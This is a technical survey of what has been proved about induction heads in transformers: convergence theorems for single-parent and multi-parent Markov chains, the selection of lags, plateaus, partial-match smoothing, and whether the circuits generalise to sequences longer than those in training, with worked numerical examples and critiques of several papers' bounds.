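The main cause is the attention sharpness. The proof guarantees an e^β of only about T^(1/12), so reaching the value of 100 used in the two-symbol example would require 10^24 tokens. The table repeats the example for other values. The predictions are long-run values, so they include the leak but no sampling error.

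| e^β | Length at which the proof guarantees it | A repeats (true 0.70) | B repeats (true 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 10,000 | 0.641 | 0.447 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^9 | 0.675 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 4 × 10^15 | 0.692 | 0.533 |
| 100 | 10^24 | 0.698 | 0.546 |

At the sharpness guaranteed for 10,000 tokens, the model would rank the two symbols in the wrong order after a B. Correcting the order would take about two billion tokens.

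A well-trained circuit should do far better than this. If e^β were 100 at a length of 10,000, the leak after an A would cause an error of about 0.002. Counting what follows the roughly 6,000 A's would have a standard error of about 0.006. The model would therefore be accurate to within about one percentage point, and most of its error would be unavoidable counting error. Like Theorem 1, Theorem 2 mainly describes the limit of long sequences.

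### The same guarantee for relative positions

*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves a similar pair of theorems for a transformer closer to those in common use. The model of Nichani and colleagues has a separate first-layer score for every pair of positions. In this transformer, the score depends only on the distance between the two positions, so all positions share the scores p_0, p_1, p_2 and so on, where p_1 is the score for the previous token. The full architecture also includes a feed-forward network and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size.

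The convergence theorem, however, concerns a reduced model that trains only these scores and a single number a_2, which plays the role of β. For a sequence of 20 tokens, this model has 21 trainable numbers, compared with 310 in the earlier reduced model. The other parts are fixed, including the feed-forward network, which always passes on the current token correctly, even while the first layer is still learning.

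The same four conditions apply to the prior. Training again has two stages: the first trains the distance scores with layer normalisation switched off, and the second trains a_2. The paper's convergence theorem bounds the excess loss by a constant times log(T + 1)/(T + 1)^(cγ), where T + 1 is the number of tokens. Theorem 8 in the appendix, called "inductive generalization", bounds the largest prediction error at the same rate for any transition matrix above the floor.

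The paper gives its own analysis only for the first stage, and that analysis closely follows the earlier one. It uses the same measure of dependence between tokens to show that the gradient favours p_1 over every other distance. Once the first layer attends to the previous token, the two reduced models are the same, and the paper takes its second-stage lemmas from Nichani and colleagues without reproving them. The transfer theorem also relies on their results. The new theorems extend the conclusion to relative positions, but they have the same floor and slow rate and don't provide independent support for either. They are also narrower in one respect, because they apply only to Markov chains and not to general dependency graphs.

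Theorem 8 as printed also omits the phrase "with probability at least 0.99", and the statement is false without it. When every transition is possible, a sequence can consist entirely of A's by chance. The model then predicts another A with certainty, whatever the true probabilities are, and a longer run of A's doesn't correct the error.

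## What is proved when a token depends on several earlier tokens?

Only one convergence theorem covers tokens with several parents, and it guarantees less than the single-parent theorems. Chen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer learns to match on a set of lags, where a lag is a distance back from the token being predicted. The prior over chains determines the set, which can leave out a true parent. If the missing parent matters on a new chain, the trained model's predictions stay wrong however long the context is.

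### One head per lag

In their task, each token depends on its parents, the tokens at n fixed lags, so a transition matrix has one row for every combination of parent tokens. As before, each training sequence gets a new matrix. The model predicts token T + 1 from the first T tokens, and the last input token continues the chain instead of being random.

The first layer has M attention heads. Their scores depend only on the distance between positions, and each position can attend to the M positions before it but not to itself. If head 1 copies the previous token, head 2 the one before that, and so on, every position holds a copy of the M tokens before it.

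A feature layer then decides which parts of this record count. It has a trainable weight c_P for every set P of at most D lags. The score between position l and the position to be predicted is

score(l) = Σ_P p_P · 1{the two histories agree at every lag in P}, with p_P = c_P² / Σ_Q c_Q²,

provided that each head copies its own lag exactly. (Otherwise a product of partial overlaps replaces the indicator.) The second layer multiplies the score by β, applies the softmax and averages the tokens. With M = 3 and D = 2, the model has 17 trainable numbers: nine position scores, seven set weights and β.

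The generalized induction head is the limit in which a single set P* has all the weight and β is infinite. It averages the tokens at all positions whose history matches the current history at every lag in P*. If no position matches, it outputs the overall symbol frequencies. In the earlier sequence A B A C A B B A B A, the next token has an A at lag 1 and a B at lag 2. If we leave out the first two positions, which have no complete history, the prediction depends on the chosen lags as follows.

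| Lags matched | Matching positions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4, 6, 9 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| {2} | 4, 8, 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| {1, 2} | 4, 9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### The three stages

Chen and colleagues train the feature weights, then the position scores, then β, each by gradient flow on the population loss with all other parameters frozen. They assume that every transition probability is at least some γ > 0 (their γ is the lower bound itself, not the lower bound times S) and that T is large enough.

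In stage one β is still tiny, at most of order T^(−3/2), so the second layer attends almost evenly. Raising c_P moves a little attention to the positions that match on P. This helps to the extent that the correct token is more common at those positions than in the sequence as a whole, and the size of the effect is proportional to how many positions match. Chen and colleagues call the resulting quantity the modified χ² information:

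Ĩ(P) = E[ μ(z_P) · ( Σ_s μ(s | z_P)² / μ(s) − 1 ) ].

Here z_P is the tokens at the lags in P, μ gives long-run frequencies under the chain, and the expectation is over the prior and z_P. Without the factor μ(z_P), Ĩ(P) would be the ordinary χ² information between a token and the tokens at those lags. The logarithm of c_P² grows at a rate of 4β Ĩ(P)/C plus a term that is the same for every set, where C is the sum of the squared weights and stays constant. Therefore c_P² grows fastest, in relative terms, for the set with the largest Ĩ, which is P*, and the total share of the other sets shrinks exponentially with training time.

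In stage two, each head whose lag belongs to P* concentrates its attention on that lag. The same kind of inequality as in the single-parent proof shows that the benefit of attending to this lag exceeds the benefit of attending to any other by at least the gap between Ĩ(P*) and the runner-up. The attention that these heads give to other lags falls roughly like 1/t. Heads whose lags are outside P* have almost no effect on the output and barely change.

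In stage three, β grows very quickly at first and then more slowly until it reaches (log T)/8, where the analysis stops. The appendix derives a later growth rate proportional to e^(−2β), which gives the logarithmic growth that the paper describes. The theorem as printed gives this rate as 1/β, which would make β grow like √t.

The labels exponential, polynomial and logarithmic describe the shapes of the curves, not how long the stages last. The speed of the first two stages is proportional to the initial β, which is tiny. If β starts as large as the theorem allows, stage one takes time of order T^(3/2) log T and stage two takes time of order T^(5/2). Stage three takes only about T^(1/4), because β itself is the weight being trained and nothing slows it down at the start.

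### How much the starting point already contains

The theorem also requires each head to start with a preference for its own lag. The score for that lag must exceed the head's other scores by at least

Δw = log(M − 1) − log[ (1 + ΔĨ / (14 Ĩ(P*)))^(1/(2M)) − 1 ],

where ΔĨ is the gap between the best set and the runner-up. Chen and colleagues describe this as "slightly breaking the symmetry" between the heads. The numbers are not slight. ΔĨ can't exceed Ĩ(P*), since the empty set has a score of zero, so with three heads each one must start with at least 98.9% of its attention on its own lag. When the best two sets are closer, the requirement is stricter.

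So stage two proves that heads that already copy almost perfectly get better at it. It does not show how a head comes to attend to its lag, whereas the single-parent proof of Nichani and colleagues starts from even attention. The condition is probably stronger than necessary, since in the paper's staged experiment, with three symbols, sequences of 100 tokens and parents at lags 1 and 2, the heads began with about 91% of their attention on their own lags. Training still selected both parents, and the attention of the two relevant heads became sharp.

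### When training drops a parent

The factor μ(z_P) penalises large sets, because a long history matches less often than a short one. The penalty is easiest to see in what Chen and colleagues call the symmetric case, where every block of tokens as long as the furthest parent's lag is equally frequent. Then μ(z_P) is S^(−|P|) for any set of lags within that range, and

Ĩ(P) = I(P) / S^|P|,

where I(P) is the ordinary χ² information. An extra lag has to multiply the information by more than S to be worth including.

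Suppose there are three symbols and the parents are at lags 1 and 2. If lag 2 alone carries information of 0.5 and both lags together carry 1.2, then lag 2 scores 0.5/3 = 0.167 and the pair scores 1.2/9 = 0.133. The pair contains more than twice as much information and still loses. (Lag 1 alone carries none here. If all pairs of neighbouring tokens are equally frequent, neighbours are independent of each other. For the same reason, the paper's remark that blocks of any length are uniform in this case can't be right for longer blocks, or no token would depend on any other.)

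Chen and colleagues identify two situations in which P* is exactly the set of true parents in the symmetric case. In the first, there is only one parent. In the second, the number of parents is known in advance and the feature layer may use only sets of that size, so every set has the same penalty. Otherwise, P* never has more lags than there are parents, but it can have fewer. Outside the symmetric case, it can also include informative tokens that are not parents.

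The paper presents the penalty as a sensible compromise, since exact matches on many lags are rare in a short context. But the penalty comes from the even attention at the start of training, and Ĩ does not depend on the sequence length T, so the penalty would be the same for a hundred tokens or a billion. With a billion tokens, there would be plenty of exact matches, and leaving out a parent would only make the predictions worse.

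### What this does on new chains

A small example with two symbols, A and B, shows the problem. In half of the training chains, each token repeats the token two places back with probability 0.9 if the previous token is A and 0.7 if it is B. In the other half, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. The previous token and the one two places back are both true parents, and all pairs of neighbouring tokens are equally frequent.

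The information is 0.36 for lag 2 alone and 0.40 for both lags, so the scores are 0.18 and 0.10. With a window of three lags and sets of at most two, lag 2 also scores higher than every other set, so training selects P* = {2}. On the first kind of chain, the ideal circuit then predicts a repeat with probability 0.8 whatever the previous token is. This probability is off by 0.1 every time, and more context doesn't help. The error already occurs on the training distribution, where it raises cross-entropy by about 0.03.

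A test chain could repeat with probability 0.9 after an A and 0.1 after a B. The parents are the same, every probability is still at least 0.1, and only the transition probabilities are new. Averaged over the previous token, a repeat has probability 0.5, so lag 2 alone does not help predict the next token. The trained circuit predicts 0.5 each time, which is off by 0.4, and its excess loss rises to 0.37. A circuit that matched on both lags would converge to the correct probabilities.

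Theorem 2 of Nichani and colleagues bounds the error for every transition matrix above the floor. Their first layer finds each token's only parent, so there is no missed parent that a new matrix could make important.

The loss of the parent is final only because of the order of training. Suppose the feature layer resumed training once β had grown. Attention would already favour positions that match on lag 2, and the gradient would measure what lag 1 adds to that. In the example the pair {1, 2} would then grow relative to {2}, provided its weight had not shrunk to exactly zero. (When Chen and colleagues trained all weights at once, the model did switch from a wrong set to the true parents partway through.)

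### What the appendix bounds

The main text states that the trained model differs from the generalized induction head by at most order T^(−1/8), but does not specify whether this holds for each chain or on average. Lemma C.6 in the appendix states that, for every transition matrix in the support of the prior, the bound holds with probability 1 − O(1/T) over the sequence. The bound applies to the sum of the absolute errors over all symbols, which is of order e^(−β) = T^(−1/8) at the end of stage three.

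Chen and colleagues derive no corollary about unfamiliar matrices, and they tested other priors only by experiment. Their proof still implies a partial corollary, because it uses membership in the support only to guarantee the probability floor and a minimum speed at which the chain forgets its past. The same argument therefore works for any other matrix that meets these two conditions with the same constants.

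What carries over is closeness to an estimator, however, and the estimator may be the wrong one. The distance from the true probabilities has three parts:

- the leak to positions that do not match, of order T^(−1/8)
- the sampling error in the counts, of order T^(−1/2) for a fixed confidence level
- the difference between the true probabilities given all parents and the average probabilities given only the tokens at the lags in P*.

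The third part doesn't depend on T. If P* contains every parent, the third part is zero, and the result is a guarantee like the one for single parents. Its exponent, 1/8, is better because it doesn't shrink with the floor as γ/24 does. If P* lacks a parent, the third part can be as large as the 0.4 in the example, and the lemma still holds.

### How long the sequences have to be

When the sequence is long and copying is exact, the leak to plain symbol frequencies follows the single-parent formula, with the frequency of one token replaced by μ(z_P*), the frequency of the whole matched history. Longer histories are rarer, so the leak is larger at the same sharpness. The table is calculated for three symbols and equally frequent histories, at the value of β where the analysis stops.

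| T | e^β at the end of stage three | Leak, one lag | Leak, two lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 79% | 92% |
| 10^8 | 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 10^16 | 100 | 2.9% | 8.3% |

At 100 tokens, the length used in the paper's experiments, a model with this sharpness would hardly use its matches. Even at 100 million tokens, half of a two-lag prediction would still come from symbol frequencies.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they apply the formula to sequences shorter than the proof allows. One of the proof's length conditions requires T/(log T)^4 to exceed a constant times a power of 1/γ. For two selected lags, with the furthest parent at lag 2, the exponent is 30. A floor of γ = 0.1 then requires at least 10^30 tokens, leaving aside the unspecified constant and several other factors. With three symbols, the floor can't be higher than 1/3, which would still require about 2 × 10^14 tokens.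 Like the single-parent theorems, this theorem is an asymptotic result.

### Circuits that exist but may not be learned

Transformers can represent the right estimator, but the theory does not show that they learn it through training. Nichani and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer with k heads in the first layer, one for each parent, and a second layer that attends to positions where all k copies match. Their convergence proof does not extend to this model.

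The construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can* has one head per layer and is much smaller than the k-head construction. With k = 3, three symbols and 100 tokens, it has about 6,100 parameters by the paper's count, compared with about 212,000 for the k-head construction. The single-head parameter count doesn't depend on k, although the precision needed for each parameter does.

The saving comes from encoding a whole history as one vector. The paper's simpler version has two heads in the first layer. One computes a weighted average of the last k tokens, with weights proportional to 1, 3, 9 and so on from the newest token to the oldest. The other does the same for the k tokens before each position. Different histories give different averages. The second layer compares the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 only when the histories match exactly.

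The construction works in principle, but it barely separates near misses from exact matches. Suppose k = 5 and two histories differ only in the most recent token, with no symbol repeated. Before rescaling, each vector has squared length 1 + 9 + 81 + 729 + 6,561 = 7,381, and the cosine between them is only 1/7,381 below 1. To give the exact match 100 times the weight of the near miss, the second layer would have to multiply the cosine by about 34,000. In the model of Chen and colleagues, where a single mismatch reduces the score to zero, a β of 4.6 would be enough. The construction lets its multiplier go to infinity. A proof that gradient descent finds the circuit would have to show that training reaches such large values or finds a better encoding.

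### Plateaus at shorter histories

When transformers are trained on such data, their loss often plateaus several times. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) trained a transformer on chains in which each token depends on the previous three. The test loss plateaued near the losses of estimators that match on zero, one, two and three tokens.

Their explanation starts from a formula for the gradient of the population loss,

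∇L = E[ Σ_s (predicted probability of s − true probability of s) · ∇ log(predicted probability of s) ].

The first factor is the error and the second is the sensitivity of the prediction to the weights. Suppose a model matches only on lag 2, as in the two-symbol example. On the first kind of chain it predicts 0.8, but the true value is 0.9 after an A and 0.7 after a B. If the sensitivity also depends only on the chain and the token at lag 2, the two errors are multiplied by the same amount and cancel. No small change to the weights can then lower the loss to first order, even though every prediction is wrong.

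Varre and colleagues prove that a model is at a stationary point if its sensitivity depends only on the chain and the last few tokens, and its predictions are correct given those tokens. They construct weights for a simplified two-layer transformer that implement estimators with shorter histories, and show that the gradient at these weights tends to zero as the sequence length and the size of the weights go to infinity. They argue that the result extends to histories with gaps, such as lags 1 and 3.

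Training may leave a stationary point, but the theorem does not establish whether it does or how long it stays nearby. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a weight c_P of exactly zero has zero gradient and stays at zero, but a slightly positive weight on a missing parent can grow. The question of how long training stays near a stationary point does not arise in the staged proof because, as Varre and colleagues point out, its heads attend to different tokens from the beginning, which removes the plateaus.

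On new data, stopping training at a plateau has the same effect as dropping a parent. Training may look finished because the loss has stopped falling, but the model matches on too short a history. Its error on the example's test chain would be 0.4 in both cases.

### Partial matches

The generalized induction head counts a position as a match only if it matches on all of P*. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a circuit that also gives weight to partial matches. Its first layer has k heads that copy the last k tokens, and its second layer adds β_i to a position's score for each lag i at which that position's history agrees with the current one. If all the β_i equal β, a position that agrees at j lags gets a weight of e^(jβ).

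For the ten-token sequence above, take k = 2 and e^β = 5. The two full matches, at positions 4 and 9, get a weight of 25 each. Positions 6 and 8 match at one lag and get 5 each, and the other four positions get 1 each. The predicted probabilities are 0.125 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.39 for C. If only full matches counted, they would be 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

D'Angelo and colleagues show that this is a mixture of estimators for all sets of lags, from the empty set to the full history. Full matches dominate the mixture when they are common, and the circuit relies on shorter histories when there are none. Statisticians built this kind of smoothing into language models long before transformers, because counts of long histories are sparse. Unlike those models, the transformer sets the proportions separately for each sequence and uses histories with gaps.

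The experiments used five symbols and two parents. When the rows of the transition matrix were independent and uniformly random, trained models spread attention over partial matches and came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. When a special token was added at the start of each sequence, the models used attention to that token as an alternative, which works like adding a constant to every count. Under a second prior, histories that share their most recent token tend to have similar continuations. In that setting, a circuit that trained only β_1 and β_2 and had its other weights set by hand did as well as fully trained transformers, including a standard one. The learned β_1 was larger than β_2, in line with the prior.

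The best sharpness therefore depends on the training conditions. For independent uniform rows, the paper gives an approximate formula for the β at which partial matches have about the same effect as the optimal added constant. This β is larger for longer sequences. With five symbols and two parents, e^β is about 7.7 for sequences of 64 tokens and 83 for 1,000.

This smoothing improves predictions on the training distribution but weakens any guarantee for new chains. At a fixed β, the numbers of full and partial matches grow at the same rate as the context gets longer, so partial matches always keep a share of the attention. With five equally frequent symbols, two lags and e^β = 10, the share on full matches approaches only 51% as the context grows, and the rest goes to positions with a different history. If the test chain behaves very differently after histories that share one token, these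 positions bias the prediction, and a longer context does not remove the bias.

The results on partial matches consist of a construction and experiments, with no convergence theorem. D'Angelo and colleagues leave open which values of β_i minimise the population loss, even for the two priors they study.

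## Does any of this cover sequences longer than those in training?

None of the convergence theorems for induction heads covers sequences longer than those in training, because each uses a single length for both training and testing. In two of the three models, the first layer has no trained scores for the extra positions or distances in a longer sequence. The third, from Chen and colleagues, runs at any length, and in their experiment its loss kept falling on sequences up to ten times as long as those in training, but their theorem doesn't cover those lengths. The remaining obstacle is the attention sharpness β, which is fixed after training. A fixed β is enough for a head that averages over many matches, but not for one that has to find a single match in a long context.

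### Where the trained scores run out

Nichani and colleagues give each position its own row of first-layer scores. Suppose training used 100 tokens and the test sequence has 1,000. Positions 1 to 100 still store their predecessors correctly, because the causal mask hides everything that comes later. Positions 101 to 1,000 have no scores, and the natural choice is to set them to zero, the value at which training starts. Each new position then attends evenly to all earlier tokens and stores their average.

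In a Markov chain with two equally common symbols and e^β = 100, for example, a trained position gets a weight of 100 if it matches the current token and 1 if it doesn't. An untrained position stores a roughly equal mix of the two symbols, so its weight is e^(β/2) = 10 whatever the current token is. At 100 tokens, all in trained positions, the matches get 99% of the attention. At 1,000 tokens, the 50 or so matches in trained positions have a total weight of 5,000, against 9,000 for the 900 untrained positions, so their share drops to 36%. At 10,000 tokens it is 5%. The model's predictions therefore move towards the overall symbol frequencies as the sequence gets longer.

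*What One Cannot, Two Can* avoids part of this problem because all positions share the previous-token score p_1, so the value learned at position 50 also applies at position 500. But the model has one score for each distance that occurs in training and none for larger distances. A token at position 1,000 can attend to a token 999 places back, and the theorem does not specify a score for that distance.

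In Chen and colleagues' model, all the distances in the first layer's window occur in training, so that layer behaves exactly the same at position 1,000 as at position 50. But the theorem assumes a fixed training length T, and the starting value of β, the duration of each stage and the final β of (log T)/8 all depend on T.

Their proof nevertheless suggests that on a longer sequence, of length T', the leak to non-matching positions would stay at order T^(−1/8), where T is the *training* length. The leak depends on β and on how common the matching history is, and neither changes with length. The sampling error would fall to order T'^(−1/2). Chen and colleagues do not state such a result, and it would be weak at realistic lengths. The 79% leak calculated earlier for one lag and 100 training tokens would still be 79% on a sequence of a million tokens.

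### The experiment at ten times the length

Chen and colleagues tested new sequence lengths and new priors together. They used the model from their staged experiment, which they had trained on sequences of 100 tokens, drawing each row of transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.01. The test sequences had the same parents as in training, but they ranged from 10 to 1,000 tokens and used Dirichlet parameters of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

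For all three parameters, the test loss tended to fall as the sequences got longer. With parameter 0.2, it rose slightly just past 100 tokens, which the paper does not explain, and then fell again. The paper concludes that the trained model generalises to longer sequences and is robust to a change of prior.

The change of prior is larger than the parameters suggest. At the training value of 0.01, a row is almost deterministic, with an average entropy of 0.03 nats. The entropy is the loss of a predictor that knows the row exactly. At the test value of 0.2, the average is 0.42 nats. In training, one example of a history is nearly always enough to predict what comes next, whereas in the test the model has to estimate frequencies. The same weights could use a longer context to do this, which is good evidence for the circuit.

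But a falling loss doesn't show that the predictions approach the true probabilities. That would require comparing it with the loss of a predictor that knows the transition matrix, and the reported curves don't include that baseline. The theorem can't show this either, even at 100 tokens, because these Dirichlet distributions regularly produce probabilities far below any lower bound that would make the theorem useful.

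### Constant sharpness in a growing context

How much a longer context should help follows from the second layer's softmax formula. The calculation below is not a result from any of the papers. Assume that the first layer copies perfectly and that a matching position gets e^β = 1,000 times the weight of a non-matching one. If m of the T positions match, their share of the attention is

m·e^β / (m·e^β + T − m).

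In the first case, the head averages over all earlier copies of the current token. Ten tokens are equally common, so m is about T/10. In the second case, only one position matches, as when a name has appeared once before in a long document and the head has to retrieve what followed it.

| Sequence length | Attention on matches, averaging head | Sampling error, averaging head | Attention on the match, single match |
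|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0.16 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.05 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.016 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.005 | 1% |

For the averaging head, the numbers of matches and non-matches grow in proportion as the sequence gets longer, so the length cancels out. When there is only a single match, it competes with more non-matches in a longer sequence.

The sampling error in the table is the standard error for a token whose true probability is 0.5. It shrinks as the sequence gets longer because the head has more examples to count, but the bias from the leak does not shrink. If that token makes up 10% of the sequence overall, a 1% leak to symbol frequencies lowers its predicted probability by about 0.004. The sampling error is larger than this bias up to roughly 160,000 tokens, and the model keeps getting noticeably better. Beyond that, more context hardly helps. The falling loss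 in Chen and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, but it doesn't show whether the remaining bias is large or small.

The bias is larger for longer histories because they match less often. With the same ten tokens and sharpness, a circuit that matched on three lags would put only half its attention on matches, whether the sequence had ten thousand tokens or ten million.

The first layer of an induction head is always in the single-match situation, since it has to pick out only the previous position. Each extra token adds a competitor unless a window keeps their number constant. Suppose that in the model of *What One Cannot, Two Can*, which has no window, p_1 gives the previous token 1,000 times the weight of any other, and untrained distances get the same score as the rest. At position 10,000, only 9% of the stored vector would then come from the previous token, and the second layer would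 have very little to match on.

Keeping 90% of the attention on a single match requires e^β to be at least nine times the number of competitors, so β has to rise by about 2.3 each time the context becomes ten times longer. In the convergence proofs, β grows with the logarithm of the length, but only because each length gets its own training run, whereas a trained model's β stays the same when the model is run on longer sequences.

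*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) shows more generally that, with bounded weights and exact arithmetic, the influence of the most recent tokens on an attention layer must fade to zero as the sequence grows. This rules out functions such as the induction head. The paper's remedy is to multiply the scores for nearby positions by log i, where i is the current position. A nearby token with a score of φ then gets an unnormalized weight of i^φ, while the rest of the context has a total weight of order i. If all other scores are zero and i is 10,000, the nearby token gets about 1% of the attention for φ = 0.5, half for φ = 1 and 99% for φ = 1.5. None of the induction-head convergence theorems uses a model with this scaling.

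### Length theorems that include training

Two groups have analyzed gradient descent and proved a guarantee for inputs longer than those in training, but both studied one-layer models on tasks other than induction.

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a retrieval task. The input is a sequence of T random vectors and a list of q positions, and the correct output is the average of the vectors at those positions. Each position has a code, a vector of small positive and negative entries that is nearly orthogonal to every other position's code. The query combines the codes of the listed positions, so attention only has to compare codes. Gradient descent on the population loss trains the attention and output matrices together, starting from zero.

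Wang and colleagues prove that if the loss at the training length T_1 is at most ε, the loss at a longer length T_2 is at most a constant times ε(T_2/T_1)². This holds up to a maximum length chosen before training, and the size of the model's position codes has to grow with the logarithm of that maximum. The result depends on drawing new random codes for every input, so that training can't tune the weights to particular codes. The model instead learns to attend to positions whose code agrees with the query, and this rule applies equally well to position 201 when training stopped at 200.

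The square comes from the same dilution as in the table. In the simpler version with exactly orthogonal codes, the share of attention that goes to wrong positions is roughly (T − q)/(q·e^C), where C is the learned sharpness. With q = 3 and e^C = 10,000, this share is 0.65% at 200 tokens and 1.3% at 400. Doubling the share quadruples the squared error. The bound therefore gets worse with length, but training to a lower loss can offset this.

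Wang and colleagues trained on sequences of 200 tokens and tested on sequences of 250, 300, 350 and 400. With fresh codes, the error on all four lengths approached zero after about 10,000 steps. With one fixed set of codes, the error levelled off above zero.

However, fresh random position codes would not make the first layer of an induction head work on longer sequences. That layer has to attend from position i to position i − 1, and independently drawn codes contain no information about the order of positions. The retrieval task doesn't have this problem because its query specifies which positions to retrieve.

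The other theorem concerns a task closer to what an induction head's second layer does. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) train a model to track a state through a series of actions. A problem consists of clauses such as x_1 = g_1(x_0) and x_2 = g_2(x_1), and a starting value for x_0. In its chain of thought, the model writes the value of each variable in turn. At each step it has to find the clause that contains the variable it has just solved and apply that clause's action. It finds the clause by matching content, and it has no positional encoding, so a longer problem contains no untrained positions. One layer is enough because each clause already holds the old and new variables side by side, so the model doesn't need a first layer that copies.

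Gradient descent on the population loss first trains the feed-forward network on one-step problems. That network is then frozen while the attention is trained on two-step problems. Huang and colleagues' first result covers sets of actions in which exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, such as addition modulo 6. They prove that the trained model solves problems of every length up to order d^c with accuracy close to 1, where d is the vocabulary size and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1.

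Dilution also limits sequence length. After training, irrelevant clauses get at most order d^(−c) of the attention, but that share grows roughly in proportion to their number, so it is no longer small at a length of about d^c. Because c is unknown, the practical limit could vary widely. Ignoring constants, a vocabulary of a million would allow 1,000 steps if c were 0.5 but only four if it were 0.1.

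In the second result, the actions are all permutations of a set of states, so many different actions lead from one given state to another. With five states, for example, 24 of the 120 permutations take state 1 to state 2. Attending to an irrelevant clause therefore often produces the right answer, which weakens the training signal for sharper attention. Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained up to length 2^k solves problems of length 2^(k+1). It can then label longer problems with its own answers and train on those to double its range again, so ten doublings take it from 2 steps to 2,048.

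They say in their informal summary that for permutations the model generalises *only* by a constant factor. The formal theorem is weaker, since it shows that the model generalises to double the training length but not that it fails beyond that. The evidence of a limit comes from their experiments. Models trained on permutations of five elements soon lost accuracy beyond the training length, while models trained on a cyclic group of six elements stayed nearly perfect at much greater lengths.

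### How long the training sequences would have to be

Other results concern how long training inputs must be to determine a learner's behaviour at all lengths. They assume that the learner has already found a model that fits the short inputs, and they do not analyse gradient descent.

Izzo and colleagues compare two one-layer transformers, which can represent the trained model and the target. If the models' outputs differ by at most ε on every input of up to N tokens, they differ by at most a constant times ε on inputs of any length. The proof takes a long input and builds a short one in which the attended tokens occur in nearly the same proportions. Each model then gives nearly the same output on both inputs, so if the two models' outputs are close on the short input, they are also close on the long one.

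The required N is the larger of two terms. The first is 2^(p/g), where p is the number of bits of numerical precision and g is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. With 16 bits, it is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and over four billion for a gap of 0.5. In this setting all scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the length, so beyond 2^(p/g) tokens the computer rounds the weight of every position below the top score to zero, and the leak disappears. The second term grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size and with 1/ε², among other factors. Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound for two-layer transformers, the depth an induction head needs. That bound assumes exact arithmetic and grows with the size of the weights.

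The assumption requires the two models to agree on *every* short input, whereas the training theorems for induction heads allow large errors on rare ones.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, idealise the learner further. It has unlimited computing time, sees the correct yes-or-no label for every binary string up to some length, and returns the simplest rule that fits. If the true rule is a finite automaton with c states, training on strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols is enough to get longer strings right too. For ten states, that is 18 symbols, or about half a million labelled strings. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets, there is no computable bound on the length needed. For C-RASP, a programming language built from counting operations that resemble attention, the sufficient length is of order P² for one-layer programs with numerical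 precision P, and of order P^(O(K)) for a class of two-layer programs with K heads.

These bounds suggest that rules of two-layer complexity may need much longer training sequences than one-layer rules. They don't establish whether gradient descent tends to find the simplest rule. They also cover only yes-or-no outputs, so they don't apply to a circuit that predicts probabilities.

### Which position encodings let the first layer extend

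For the part of the circuit that depends on position, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) study when a single attention head that uses only positions can carry a pattern over to longer sequences, in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*. They prove theorems about attention scores fitted directly to the desired pattern at a short length, but do not analyse gradient descent on a transformer.

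The method first fits the scores so that each position attends most strongly to its target, for example the previous token. It then applies the same scores to a longer sequence and measures the share of new positions whose strongest attention still falls on the target. A share of 1 means the pattern transfers completely.

The paper's main theorem gives an exact condition for scores that depend only on distance and are highest at a single distance. The pattern transfers if and only if the target is at the same distance for all but a vanishing share of the new positions and the encoding can produce a peak at that distance. The first layer of an induction head meets the first requirement because its target is always one place back. Copying from half a sequence ago does not meet it, because the distance grows with the sequence length.

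Whether an encoding meets the second requirement varies.

- RoPE, which rotates vectors by an angle proportional to their position, can produce a peak at distance 1.
- ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to distance. A straight line has its maximum at one end, so a single positional head can't peak at the previous token.
- Sinusoidal encodings add fixed waves to the token vectors. Suitable scores exist at every length, but fitting at the short length doesn't find them. At 60 tokens only 45% of the new positions have the right peak.
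- Learned absolute encodings have a separate vector for each position, like the rows of scores in the model of Nichani and colleagues. If new positions get random vectors, the head picks the right one out of n untrained candidates with a probability of at most 1/n.

To test the theory, Han and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of up to 20 tokens and evaluated them on sequences of 30 to 80, taking 2,625 measurements across five positional encodings, seven tasks and three model sizes. In the one-layer, one-head models, 6 of the 35 combinations of encoding and task generalised to longer sequences. The computed share was 1.00 for all six and at most 0.36 for the rest. On the previous-token task at 60 tokens, accuracy was 0.87 with RoPE and 0.08 with learned absolute encodings, which is chance level for the 12-token vocabulary. The computed share predicted generalisation no better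 than the rule of thumb that relative encodings extend fixed distances and absolute encodings extend fixed positions.

The theorem requires only that the target has the highest score, however little attention it gets. A head can satisfy this at every length while its weight on the previous token shrinks towards zero, as in the single-match column of the table. The theorem therefore establishes that the first layer gives the previous token the highest score, but doesn't guarantee that the second layer gets a usable copy of that token.

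Han and colleagues also trained two-layer models with four heads on an induction task, where the answer is the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Their theory doesn't cover this task because the target depends on content.

| Encoding | Accuracy in training (up to 20 tokens) | Accuracy at 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| RoPE | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| None | 0.76 | 0.34 |
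| Learned absolute | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Sinusoidal | 0.98 | 0.26 |

Four of the five models almost solved the task in training, but three of those four lost more than half their accuracy at three times the training length. Han and colleagues attribute the differences to how well each positional encoding supports a previous-token head. That can't be the whole explanation, because the RoPE models of the same size still reached 0.85 accuracy on the previous-token task at 60 tokens.

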